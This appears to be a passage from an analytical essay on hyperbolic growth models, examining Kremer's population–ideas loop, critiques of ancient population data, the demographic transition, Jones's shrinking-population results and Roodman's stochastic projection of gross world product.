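Jones's 1999 paper keeps the loop between population and ideas but argues that population was not the main cause of the Industrial Revolution. Its model starts in 25,000 BC and moves in steps of 25 years. People choose how many children to have, deaths fall as consumption rises, and inventors produce ideas according to the general research equation. Unlike in Kremer's model, only some people are inventors. Their share of the workforce equals the share of output that society pays for inventions, which Jones treats as a measure of property rights, broadly defined to include patronage and prizes.

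In Jones's model, as in Kremer's, the loop accelerates only if ψ exceeds (1−α)(1−φ). If ψ falls short, technology and population still grow forever, but diminishing returns to land absorb the gains and living standards never take off. Jones sets φ at 1/2, and sets ψ at 3/4 on the ground that inventors often duplicate each other's work. With land's share again at a third, B is about 0.58 if the reward for invention stays constant. That is weaker acceleration than Kremer's exponent of 1, and something else has to make up the difference.

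In the simulation, the yearly number of new ideas rises about 110,000-fold between the earliest period and the twentieth century. Jones splits this rise into three factors that multiply together: 108 from the larger population, 4 from earlier ideas making later ones easier, and 245 from better rewards for inventors. On these figures, property rights were the most important cause.

Jones chose the reward for invention in each period to make the simulated population match the historical one, so the 245 is a residual rather than a measurement of property rights. It covers whatever people and earlier ideas fail to explain, which would include schooling, printing and the scientific method. It also depends heavily on ψ. If we replace Jones's 3/4 with Kremer's 6/5 and keep the other figures, the population's contribution rises from 108 to about 1,800, and the part left for property rights falls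 from 245 to about 15.

Jones used history to check φ. He rejected higher values as implausible because they implied that people around 5000 BC devoted as much as 5% of output to rewarding inventors, a level not reached again until the twentieth century. This check is sensible, but it is loose for such an important parameter.

Jones also ran the simulation with the reward for invention held at its nineteenth-century level. An industrial revolution still happened, but more than 300 years later. If the simulation is roughly right, someone in 1800 who understood the population loop perfectly could have foreseen the acceleration and still been wrong about its date by centuries.

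## The evidence for and against Kremer's model

Kremer tested the model against the history of world population and against regions that had no contact with each other for thousands of years.

### Growth regressed on population

Kremer split the time from one million BC to 1990 into 37 periods and fitted a line relating the average population growth rate in each period to the population at its start. The simple model implies a positive slope and an intercept of zero, while the slope would be zero if technology improved at a pace unrelated to population. The fitted slope, used in the worked example, was 0.524 percentage points of yearly growth per billion people, with a standard error of 0.026. The intercept was close to zero, and population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates (an R² of 0.92). The table shows this result with some of the variations Kremer tried.

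| Data | Periods | Slope | Standard error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main series | 37 | 0.524 | 0.026 | 0.92 |
| Main series from 200 BC | 27 | 0.537 | 0.033 | 0.91 |
| Main series, long periods weighted more | 37 | 0.504 | 0.037 | 0.62 |
| Main series in roughly 200-year steps | 11 | 1.11 | 0.155 | 0.85 |
| Deevey's estimates | 10 | 0.522 | 0.030 | 0.98 |
| Clark's estimates | 18 | 0.497 | 0.058 | 0.82 |
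| Durand's estimates | 5 | 0.816 | 0.062 | 0.98 |

Kremer gave long periods more weight because a plague or war can distort a single century, but its effect averages out over ten thousand years. This weighting hardly changed the slope but lowered R² to 0.62. The 200-year steps give a steeper slope because, in the model, growth speeds up within each step.

Kremer also estimated the scale exponent B instead of assuming it. The weighted estimate was 1.03 (standard error 0.08). Other versions gave values from 0.91 to 1.43, and Kremer warned that the data did not distinguish sharply between them.

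When Kremer tested for a change in the relationship, he found little sign of one with weights. Without them, he found signs of breaks around 200 BC and 1960, and also a break in 1800 when he ended the data in 1960. Errors in neighbouring periods were also more alike than they should have been. The Durbin–Watson statistic, which is about 2 when successive errors are unrelated, was 1.10 without weights and 0.84 with them.

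Kremer's main series and Deevey's give nearly the same slope, 0.524 and 0.522, despite very different estimates of ancient populations. The main series, which relies on an atlas by McEvedy and Jones for most of the period it covers, has 7 million people in 4000 BC, while Deevey's has 86.5 million. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because modern populations are so much larger than ancient ones that the recent figures, on which the series roughly agree, largely determine the slope. In the main series, the seven periods since 1920 account for about three-quarters of the variation in population. The regression is therefore good evidence that growth was much faster in the twentieth century than before, but weak evidence about how it sped up over the previous ten thousand years.

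### The ancient population figures

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found very little support for a hyperbolic trend over those ten thousand years. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Later figures draw on sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses but still involve a lot of guesswork.

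The population estimate for the year 1 is especially important. Kremer reports that population growth doubled from 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1 to 0.073% a year between then and 1600. Both rates assume that 170 million people were alive in the year 1. Durand's estimate, which Kremer prints in an appendix, is 300 million. Using it in the main series changes the rates to 0.043% and 0.037%, so growth no longer accelerates.

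Kremer anticipated some of these worries. Random errors should hide the relationship between population and growth rate, because an estimate that is too low for one date makes the growth that follows look too fast. Compilers might also have let their own theories shape the numbers, but McEvedy and Jones seem to have believed that population rose after major inventions and then levelled off, which would have worked against Kremer's result. These points about bias are fair, but they cannot make up for missing information.

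Garfinkel also fitted a growth law with a free exponent, B, to the population data up to 1700. The confidence interval for B ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. This excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes zero, so these data do not rule out exponential growth before 1700.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that fitting yearly growth rates was a poor way to look for a slow change and that comparing dates far apart was better. If population grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, the same rate over the preceding 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000, far more than anyone thinks it grew. But Christiano accepted that the figure for the year 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase over the earlier period, which is much more plausible. Kremer's series has about a 42-fold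 increase over that period. Christiano provisionally agreed that the data could not show whether growth had been accelerating before the Industrial Revolution.

Roodman objected that the critique mostly targeted B = 1, even though any B above zero leads to a singularity. He is right, and much of Garfinkel's interval lies above zero. Roodman also thought it unfair to say that Kremer's regression showed only that growth had risen, since Kremer had stated a statistical model and checked whether the errors fit its assumptions. That is an advantage over judging curves by eye, but the Durbin–Watson figures suggest that the errors did not fit those assumptions especially well.

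The number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period gives a rough estimate of population that does not depend on the old population tables. Garfinkel judged the best-grounded series of these data to be at least weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth. Several of the series show a surge that the original papers attribute to the start of intensive farming in the region. Christiano doubted that such counts could track population while people were changing how they lived and what they left behind, and Garfinkel gave about a one-in-three chance that the data were useless for this question.

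Garfinkel had two further objections to the model itself. First, it probably gives too much credit to invention, because farming populations also grew by clearing land, acquiring draft animals and spreading existing crops. Second, it may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if researchers estimate one key parameter from more recent data. This can happen because, by the formula, B falls to zero or below if the difficulty of finding ideas rises fast enough.

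Population grew faster under farming than under foraging, and this is the only acceleration that would remain despite large errors in the ancient data. Kremer estimates that population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, about a fiftieth of the rate over the next ten thousand years. Even if there were ten times as many people in 10,000 BC as Kremer assumed, growth after that date would still have been several times faster than before. But this difference between the two eras does not show that growth accelerated smoothly within either of them.

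### Yakovenko and the break around 1700

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, argues that one curve cannot cover the whole record. The growth rate in this account is the sum of a constant and a part proportional to population:

growth rate of N = 1/T + N/C

Growth is nearly exponential when the population N is small, because the constant 1/T dominates, and close to the B = 1 hyperbola when N is large. Yakovenko fits the equation separately to 10,000 BC–1700 and 1700–2000, with different constants for each period. For the earlier period, T is 2,800 years (the abstract has 2,080, apparently a slip).

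If we convert the constant C into the units of Kremer's slope, each additional billion people adds about 0.09 percentage points to yearly growth in the earlier fit and 0.38 in the later one, compared with Kremer's 0.52 for all of history. Growth was therefore already super-exponential before 1700, but additional people raised the growth rate only about a quarter as much as they did afterwards. The earlier curve becomes infinite in 3130 and the later one in 2030, so someone extrapolating in 1700 from a perfect fit to the past would have put the singularity 1,100 years later than the later fit does.

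Yakovenko attributes the change to fossil fuels. Between 1700 and 2000, atmospheric carbon dioxide rose almost linearly with population, by about 17.7 parts per million for each additional billion people. The theory describes a feedback loop much like Kremer's. Population growth depends on a "fitness" variable representing what civilization has achieved, and fitness grows in proportion to both itself and population. Yakovenko uses excess carbon dioxide as the measure of fitness after 1700.

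This correlation is weak evidence for the loop, because more people burning fuel would produce more carbon dioxide whether or not the fuel made population grow faster. The timing is also a problem. In the exchange with Christiano, Garfinkel notes that coal did not matter much until the nineteenth century, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas may have caused much of the earlier surge in population. Christiano also thought that fossil fuels did not match the timing of the acceleration.

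The dates depend on the fit as well. In the abstract of his talk *The Mathematics of Population Growth* (2024), Yakovenko placed the switch between 1600 and 1700 and the singularity in 2026. The paper, a year later, puts them at 1693 and 2030.

To keep the curve from reaching infinity, Yakovenko adjusts it with a formula from physics, arguing that growth cannot keep accelerating once its timescale is as short as a human life. Population then peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062, an average net loss of 75 million people a year. About 60 million people a year die at present, so births would have to nearly stop or deaths rise enormously. The adjusted curve fits the data from 1700 to 2023 well, but it does not model births and deaths separately, which would have made this problem visible.

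The case that the pace of growth changed is stronger than the case that fossil fuels caused the change. Kremer also thought it plausible that research productivity rose around the Industrial Revolution. If it did, more people did produce more ideas, but the strength of that effect changed over time, and forecasting requires knowing its present strength.

### Regions separated by the sea

Comparing isolated regions avoids some of these problems, because it does not require a population figure for every century. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If the regions began with similar technology and population density, those with more land had more people and should have advanced faster.

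By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with their farming, cities and calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked some mainland tools, including the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The last people on Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. The five regions therefore ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. Kremer puts the chance of this match at 1 in 120 if technology and land area were unrelated, or 1 in 24 without Flinders Island.

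Those odds suggest that land area had something to do with technology, but they don't show why. A larger landmass is likely to have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, more climates in which to try them, and more neighbouring societies to trade with. These advantages would produce much the same ranking even if the number of inventors had no effect. The Old World had many more people than the Americas but no potatoes or maize until after 1500, and the spread of these crops suggests that the available plants did limit population. Five regions are too few to tell such explanations apart.

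Kremer's other examples are Britain and Japan. The sea cut Britain off from the continent around 5500 BC, and it fell behind. Immigrants brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC. This is good evidence that contact spreads technology, which Kremer's argument also requires, but it is little help in estimating how much each additional person contributes.

Kremer also tried to predict the population densities of 1500. He assumed that contact between regions ended in 10,000 BC, that land was equally good everywhere, and that every region began with about 0.031 people per square kilometre. He then chose the slope that gave the correct density for the Old World.

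| Region | Land (million km²) | Recorded density, 1500 (people per km²) | Density in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38.43 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.69 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Kremer's model predicts less than a sixth of the recorded density for the Americas, and the recorded figure comes from the low end of published estimates. Australia and Tasmania fit much better. But the model predicts that their densities hardly changed in 11,500 years, so a model in which small populations never invented anything would fit them about as well.

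Matching the Old World figure creates a problem that the table doesn't show, because it requires a slope of 3.35 percentage points per billion people, over six times the regression slope. With that slope, the Old World's population would have been growing by 1.4% a year in 1500 and would have become infinite around 1573. But in Kremer's own data, world population grew by about 0.25% a year during the sixteenth century.

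Kremer suggests several reasons for the mismatch. If there were 10 million people in 10,000 BC, and sub-Saharan Africa counted as a separate region, the predicted density for the Americas would rise to about 0.2. That is closer, but the result depends heavily on a population estimate that nobody can check. The ranking is better evidence for the model than the calibrated densities are.

### Population size and complex tools

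Tasmania poses another problem for Kremer's simple equation. In that equation, technology can only improve as long as anyone is alive, but the Tasmanians lost technology. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, lists bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, fishing spears and boomerangs among the things they probably lost over about 8,000 years.

Henrich's explanation is that skills wear away when people copy them. Each generation tries to learn from its most skilled member, and most learners end up worse than their teacher. A few do better by luck or talent, and a large population is more likely to include someone who does. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, restate the model, in which average skill z changes each generation by

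Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Here α is the average loss in copying, β measures how much learners vary, ε is a constant of about 0.58, and N is the number of people who share information. Skill declines if N is below e^(α/β − ε). For example, if α is nine times β, a skill needs about 4,500 people to survive. Kremer's estimates of Tasmania's population range from 1,200 to 5,000.

*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) challenges the assumption that people learn from the best. In simulations, population size had no effect on skill when learners copied only a parent or the most common behaviour. Field studies suggest that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents. Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that a decline in skill must lead to simpler tools. If a disease leaves a group with fewer and less skilled net fishers,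 and its catch falls from 100 fish a day to 90, the group may keep using nets because it has fewer people to feed.

Henrich and colleagues have a good answer to the point about parents. If people copy the best only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by p, which slows change but doesn't alter the population needed to maintain the skill. The effect disappears only if nobody learns from an unusually skilled person, and there is evidence that people do, such as Aka foragers in central Africa, who learn from great hunters.

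Researchers also disagree about what makes a tool complex. Henrich's model is about how hard a skill is to copy. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) instead used Herbert Simon's definition, based on how far the parts of a thing depend on one another, and found that population size mattered much less.

Evidence from actual societies is mixed. Researchers have used population size to explain differences in tools among Pacific islands and in much older societies. *On the antiquity of language* cites Kline and Boyd's study of Oceania, among other work, when arguing that Neanderthals had simpler technology partly because their population was so small. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger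 populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. This result is more persuasive because Collard later became one of the theory's main critics.

Hunter-gatherers seem to be different. According to *Expanding the causal menu*, several surveys found that the risk of running short of food or other resources predicted tool complexity better than population density did. It also quotes a review by Collard and colleagues in which more than two-thirds of tests did not support the population hypothesis.

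Henrich and colleagues object that many of the negative tests used census figures, although the theory concerns everyone who shares information. Kremer makes the same distinction when he counts all the inventors whose ideas can reach Belgium. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test without measuring contact between groups. Laboratory experiments can control who learns from whom, and several have found that group size and connections affect how much skill accumulates. Because these experiments use short, artificial tasks, they show that the effect can happen but not how much it mattered over thousands of years.

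Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), a summary of the critique, says the archaeological record in Tasmania conflicts with the models. Henrich and colleagues left their reply on Tasmania for a separate paper because it would require a detailed review of the evidence. They add that little in their theory depends on this one example. Kremer's argument relies more on Tasmania, which is one of only five regions in his comparison.

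Even if Henrich is right about Tasmania, his equation does not support Kremer's hyperbola. The change in skill, Δz, rises with the logarithm of the population N, so each doubling of N adds about 0.69β to Δz. If z is the logarithm of technology and population follows technology as Kremer assumes, then technology grows as a double exponential, as in Lee's model, once the population is large enough for skill to improve. It never becomes infinite. Other models of culture give a stronger effect. In *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, groups combine their inventions when they meet, some combinations allow the land to support more people, and small changes in population have disproportionately large effects on the number of inventions. Evidence that larger groups keep better tools would fit either model, so it cannot establish that population growth leads to a singularity.

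## How the demographic transition broke the population loop

In Kremer's loop, better technology increases the population by making people richer, because richer people raise more surviving children. That was true for most of history, but above some level of income, richer populations began to have fewer children. This fall in births is part of the demographic transition, in which death rates fall and birth rates follow.

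World population growth peaked at 2.3% in 1963, according to Our World in Data's *Population Growth*. (Kremer's figure of 2.0% is the average for the 1960s.) Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations data, puts the population at 8.30 billion in July 2026 and this year's growth at 0.83%. At that population, the slope Kremer fitted to the historical record implies growth of 4.3%, or about 360 million more people a year. Our World in Data reports only 132 million births a year and 63 million deaths.

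The difference, 69 million, is close to the 67 million a year that Kremer's figures give for the 1960s, when the population was less than half as large. The yearly increase reached 88 million in the 1980s and then fell. Between the 1960s and 2026, the growth rate fell roughly in inverse proportion to population, which corresponds to a scale exponent B of about −1. Kremer estimated B at about +1 for all of history up to 1990.

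### The turning point in Kremer's model

Kremer's fuller model, in which population takes time to respond to income, allows for this reversal. The population growth rate is a function n(y) of income per person, y. It is negative at very low incomes because many people die, and it reaches zero at m, where births and deaths balance. It then rises to a maximum at an income Kremer calls y* and falls beyond that.

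With land's share at a third, population has to grow three times as fast as technology to keep income steady. When technology improved by 0.1% a year, population had to grow by only 0.3%, and an income slightly above m could produce that growth. As the population grew and technology sped up, population had to grow faster to keep income steady. Only a higher income could produce that faster growth, so income crept upwards.

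This cannot continue past y*. If technology improves by 2% a year, population would have to grow by 6% a year to hold income steady, and world population has never grown even half that fast. Once technology outpaces the fastest population growth that any income can produce, income rises more quickly and passes y*. Population growth then declines because people are richer and have fewer children. Kremer contrasts this with a decline caused by overpopulation and environmental collapse.

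Because the growth rate n(y) has a maximum, the population could grow at most exponentially and would stay finite even if fertility never fell. If growth had stayed at 2% a year from 1960, there would now be about 11 billion people. The ceiling on growth therefore explains why the population would be 11 billion rather than infinite, and the decline in growth since then explains why it is only 8.3 billion.

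The fuller model explains the slowdown but did not predict it. Kremer published it thirty years after growth peaked, and chose the shape of n(y) partly because studies had already found that fertility falls with income in modern times. The theory also does not determine how high y* is, so someone who had this model in 1960 would have expected population growth to slow eventually but would have needed other evidence to say when.

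### Why richer families have fewer children

The economist T. Paul Schultz argued that higher wages raise the cost of having children, because parents lose more earnings for each hour they spend on childcare. But higher wages also give parents more money to spend on children. In *Unified Growth Theory*, a survey of a theory he helped develop, Galor (2024) notes that these two effects cancel out under a common assumption about preferences. In that case, something else has to reduce the number of children.

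One candidate is education, which Gary Becker emphasized. Suppose a household first earns enough to eat, then spends its remaining time on children, up to a fifth of its working time, and each child takes 5% of that working time. If earning enough to eat takes 90% of its time, it can raise two children. If wages rise by an eighth, food takes 80% and it can raise four. If wages then double, it still has four, because it already spends the full fifth on children. But if schooling becomes worthwhile and each child takes 10% of the household's time, it has two. In this invented example, higher wages first increase the number of children and then make no difference, and fertility falls because each child takes more time.

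Higher wages for women can reduce fertility even without more schooling. If mothers do most of the childcare, a rise in women's wages relative to men's increases the cost of a child by a larger percentage than it increases the household's income, so the two effects no longer cancel. Galor and David Weil proposed an account of this kind in 1992. Another explanation, from Robert Willis, is that parents who don't depend on their children for support in old age have less reason to raise many of them.

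Falling child mortality is only part of the explanation for slower population growth. Galor says that a few centuries ago one in four newborns died before their first birthday. A couple who wanted two children to survive infancy therefore needed an average of 2.7 births, compared with barely more than two where almost all infants survive. Lower mortality thus reduces the number of births this couple needs but leaves the number of survivors the same, so population growth does not slow. It slows only if parents had been having more children than this average as insurance and stop when the risk falls.

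Some evidence for a trade-off between having more children and investing more in each comes from before the transition. Galor describes a study of nearly half a million descendants of European settlers in Quebec between 1608 and 1800. After several generations, settlers with moderately sized families had more descendants than those with the largest families, because their children were more likely to survive, marry, learn to read and have children themselves. This supports the trade-off, but not the claim that demand for education caused the modern decline. Investing more in fewer children eventually gave the Quebec settlers more descendants, whereas people in rich countries now have too few children to replace themselves.

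A study of 223 countries from 1962 to 2019, also cited by Galor, supports the idea that trade affects fertility differently in different economies. Industrial countries specialize in goods that need skilled workers, so parents there have more reason to pay for schooling. Parents have less reason to do so in countries that export goods made with unskilled labour, and fertility falls later there. If this is right, fertility depends on what a country produces as well as how rich it is.

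The spread of low fertility also makes a single worldwide value of y* unlikely. *Демографічний обвал*, a Ukrainian news report by Андрійко from September 2026, cites US Census Bureau figures on countries with about 2.1 births per woman or fewer, the level that keeps a population constant in the long run. Over 71% of people lived in such countries in 2023, up from about 45% in 2013. The 2023 group includes Bangladesh and Vietnam, which are still much poorer than western Europe. Contraception, schooling and the idea of a small family can reach a country before high wages do.

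### Unified growth theory

Kremer assumed that population growth would fall at high incomes. In a model published in 2000, Galor and Weil derived this fall from the same loop that had caused the acceleration. Galor uses the term "unified growth theory" for models that cover the whole sequence from stagnation to modern growth, including the change in fertility.

For most of history, their model behaves much like Kremer's, and income stays near subsistence. But technological progress gradually speeds up, until change is fast enough that educated people cope with it better. Parents then begin to put some of their resources into schooling. At first the demand for education is modest, and rising incomes let families have more children as well as educate them better, so population and income per person both grow. As technological progress speeds up further, education becomes more valuable and parents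 choose to have fewer children, so population growth offsets less of the rise in output.

Mathematically, the poor but stable state disappears when a slowly changing variable passes a threshold, so no outside shock is necessary. Galor compares this to water in a kettle, which shows little change as it warms and then boils.

Even if someone in 1800 had accurately measured both directions of the loop between people and ideas and found that each still held, a forecast of ever faster population growth would have failed, because faster technological change was going to alter how parents responded to income. Measuring a link at the present pace of growth does not show that it will hold at a much faster pace.

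Economists built the theory after the transition to reproduce stagnation, then a population boom, then falling fertility, so its success in reproducing that sequence doesn't test it. Evidence for the theory's individual parts is more useful. Galor cites many studies supporting the early, Malthusian part, including comparisons of countries from the year 1 to 1500.

Second, more than one loop leads to the same result. In 2002, Galor and Omer Moav proposed a version that depends on the population's makeup instead of its size. In their model, parents more inclined to educate their children earned more and had more surviving descendants, so this inclination spread and sped up technology. Because that version ends in the same fall in fertility, the historical sequence cannot show that the number of inventors drove the acceleration.

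### What forecasters could have known in 1960

In 1960 world population was still above the doomsday curve, so the world totals gave little reason for doubt. National records gave more reason, because fertility had begun to fall in France in the late eighteenth century and in other industrial countries during the nineteenth and early twentieth. Galor says that some economies went through the transition more than a century before others.

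Births had risen again in several rich countries after the Second World War, so someone looking at the United States during the baby boom could reasonably have wondered whether the earlier decline was permanent.

The doomsday formula could also have been checked without a theory of why people have children. Von Foerster and colleagues thought that halving the birth rate would stop population growth, so births must have been about twice deaths. With growth of about 1.9% a year, births came to roughly 3.8% of the population each year and deaths to 1.9%. Even if nobody had died, growth at that birth rate could not have exceeded 3.8%. The formula's growth rate passes 3.8% around 2001. Staying on the curve after that would have required a higher birth rate than in 1960, but birth rates in industrial countries had mostly been falling for a century.

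Demographers at the time expected growth to stop accelerating. The UN's 1957 projection implied average growth of 2.0% a year between 1980 and 2000, compared with 2.8% in the doomsday formula. The actual rate was about 1.6%, so the UN underestimated the slowdown. People seem to have had good reasons to reject the curve well before 2026, but no good way to tell how quickly poorer countries would adopt smaller families.

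Demographers now know about the transition, but they still find it hard to predict when population will peak. The UN Population Division's newest full revision, *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), projects a peak of about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s and a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It gives an 80% chance that population will peak this century, up from the UN's estimate of about 30% a decade earlier. Researchers at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, expect an earlier peak of about 9 billion around 2056 if current trends continue, according to RZN.info's *Axios* (2026), a news summary.

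Population totals respond slowly to falling fertility because past growth leaves many young people who have yet to become parents. Women now have 2.3 children on average, which is close to the replacement level and down from 3.3 in 1990. Yet the UN Population Division expects the world to add about 1.4 billion people by 2054 because today's population is young. Births per woman were therefore a better test than total population of whether the loop still held, since they can fall for decades before the population stops growing.

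### Ideas from a shrinking population

After the transition, people still produce ideas and ideas still make people richer, but higher incomes no longer lead to more people, so the loop is broken. In Kremer's fuller model, technology can keep accelerating for a while after population growth peaks, because the population is still rising. In the long run, if φ is below 1 so that ideas get harder to find, income growth depends on population growth. With Kremer's estimates of φ and ψ and land's share at a third, each percentage point of population growth supports 1.67 points of income growth. The present population growth rate of 0.83% would support income growth of about 1.4% a year, and a constant population could not support income growth indefinitely.

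Raising the share of people who do research can delay this, as can training more people in countries that have so far contributed few inventions, since ideas cross borders. But the share cannot exceed 100%. Suppose one person in a hundred does research and the population falls by 1% a year. For the number of researchers to keep growing by 2% a year, their share would have to rise by about 3% a year, and everyone would be a researcher after about 150 years.

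Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works out what happens if the population keeps shrinking and the share of researchers doesn't change. The model uses the same general research equation as before but leaves out land, so income per person rises in line with technology. If φ is 1, technology's growth rate is proportional to population. When population falls at a rate η, a growth rate that starts at g0 becomes g0·e^(−ηt) after t years. All the growth that will ever happen, measured in logarithms, is the sum of these rates over time:

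g0/η

If income starts out growing by 1% a year while population falls by 1% a year, income levels off at e (about 2.7) times its present level as the population approaches zero. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result.

The limit is lower if new ideas get harder to find. Jones uses estimates by Bloom and colleagues that imply a φ of about −2 or −1, depending on how much researchers duplicate one another's work. Income then ends up only 60% to 90% higher than today. The table compares a constant population with one shrinking by 1% a year. It gives income as a multiple of its present level, with growth starting at 1% and ψ equal to 1.

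| Population | Ideas no harder to find (φ = 1), after 100 years | After 1,000 years | Ideas harder to find (φ = −2), after 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.7 | 22,000 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Shrinking 1% a year | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

When ideas get harder to find, a constant population does not produce rapid growth either, but its income has no upper limit. Jones stresses this difference between a small population and a shrinking one, whose income does have a limit. If population instead grew by 1% a year and φ were −2, income would be about 40 times its present level after a thousand years.

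With population falling by 1% a year, income in these harder cases gets halfway to its final level in about 49 to 73 years. Jones's article gives 85 to 133 years for parameters it describes as the same, but those figures match a decline of 0.5% a year.

A 1% decline is much faster than anything the UN projects for the world this century. Our World in Data, using the UN's figures, gives a decline of only 0.1% for 2100. At that rate, even with φ at −2, income would level off at 3.1 times its starting level instead of 1.6, and only after centuries. Jones also describes ways the decline might end. Fertility could recover as the status of women improves, or groups with large families could become a larger share of the population. Jones cites the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, where women have had more than seven children on average in recent decades. Population would then grow again, but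 this would restore Kremer's loop only if better technology once more led people to have larger families, or if machines could do the work of the missing researchers.

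## Projecting gross world product from its own history

After the 1960s, population growth slowed sharply, but growth in world output slowed much less because people kept getting richer. Output can also raise its own growth without more births, since a richer world can spend more on research, schools and machines. This is one reason Roodman chose gross world product over population when he looked for a long-run growth law.

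His series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The first figure is 4 million people times $400 a year, an estimate of subsistence income. The population figures until 1400 come from McEvedy and Jones, as most of Kremer's do, so the early part of the series adds little evidence independent of Kremer's.

### Random shocks in the growth law

Kremer's regression treats each departure from the curve as a separate error. Real shocks have lasting effects. If growth depends on the level of output, a plague that lowers output also lowers the growth rate, and the economy falls further behind where it would have been. Roodman took a method from financial mathematics that builds this in:

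dY = (s · Y^(1+B) + δ · Y) dt + σ · √(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

Y is GWP. The term with s is the growth law from the first section, and δ is a constant rate of decay, which Roodman estimates at only 0.003% a year. The last term adds a random push at every instant. dW is the push, equally likely to be up or down, and σ sets its typical size. The square root is there mainly to keep the equation solvable.

Without shocks, Y^(−B) falls along a straight line, and Y explodes, or becomes infinite, when the line reaches zero. Random shocks make the path irregular, so the date of the explosion becomes a probability distribution. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language account of the work, shows twenty simulated histories that all start from the actual output of 10,000 BC. One explodes by 3000 BC, and some have not exploded by AD 5000.

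Roodman also tested the method on artificial data with a known B. Its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for a regression like Kremer's, so it is more precise if the equation is right.

### An explosion in 2047

Roodman's preferred fit gives B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from 2019 output, the fit puts the median explosion year at 2047, with a standard error of eight years, and the probability that output never explodes at about 10^−69.

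The 10^−69 probability is so small because, in the fitted equation, decay outweighs growth only when world output is below about $69 million a year. Output in 2019 was a million times higher, and the shocks in the equation are far too small to bring it down that far. The calculation assumes the equation holds forever, so it leaves out the chance that the equation is wrong, which is surely much greater than 10^−69.

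The date when Roodman's equation projects infinite gross world product is less stable than its standard error suggests. It ranges from 2041 to 2073 depending on whether he includes estimates from before 10,000 BC and whether he uses annual figures or one per decade after 1950.

| Series | B (standard error) | Median explosion year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| GWP | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) |
| World population | 0.56 (0.07) | 2175 (48) |
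| GWP per person | 1.70 (0.34) | 2028 (5) |
| GDP per person, France | 0.95 (0.26) | 2065 (43) |

GWP is population times GWP per person, so the first three medians cannot all be right. If income per person were infinite in 2028, total output would be too. Roodman warns that the equation suits GWP better than the other series because society reinvests its output, not its income per person. This is a fair defence of the first row. But his own theory with several inputs implies that the quantities all explode, or collapse, at the same time, and the separate fits give widely different dates.

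The projected date of the explosion has also moved later as new data came in. Roodman's GWP series gives 2031 with data up to 2000 and 2047 with data up to 2019, so nineteen more years of data moved the date by sixteen years. Projections based on population have also moved later, though their methods differ. Von Foerster and colleagues got 2026 with data up to the 1950s, Johansen and Sornette got 2078 from their simplest fit with data up to 1998, and Roodman got 2175 with data up to 2019.

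Johansen and Sornette acknowledged that such data determine a date poorly. Many different curves fitted almost equally well, with typical errors only a few percent apart. They then added oscillations that speed up as the singularity approaches, which gave their date of 2052. I would not count its closeness to Roodman's 2047 as confirmation, because the two studies describe largely the same history and use different laws. For world output, Johansen and Sornette fitted the hyperbola to the logarithm of GDP, a much more explosive law than Roodman's.

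### The industrial surge and the slower growth since

If Roodman's equation were right, actual output would be equally likely to fall at any percentile of its predictions, and one result would not help predict the next. To check this, he fitted the equation to data up to 1700 and simulated output through 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He did the same for 1870 and 1913, each time using all the earlier data, and actual output was again above the 90th percentile. One such result could be luck, but three in a row suggest that the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern.

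Since 1960 the prediction errors have gone the other way, and in the preferred fit each observation falls lower in its predicted range than the one before. In the table, the middle column gives the growth rates that Roodman's fitted constants imply if each period starts from actual output and there are no further shocks. The last column gives the growth rates in his data.

| Period | Yearly growth implied by the fit | Actual yearly growth |
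|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.4% | 3.6% |

Growth on the fitted curve quadrupled over these seventy years, while actual growth fell. No single miss since 1980 is large compared with the shocks in the equation, but the gap keeps widening. Output grew by 2.9% in 2019, the last year of the series. The fit implies growth of about 8% a year for the following ten years, which would more than double world output by 2029.

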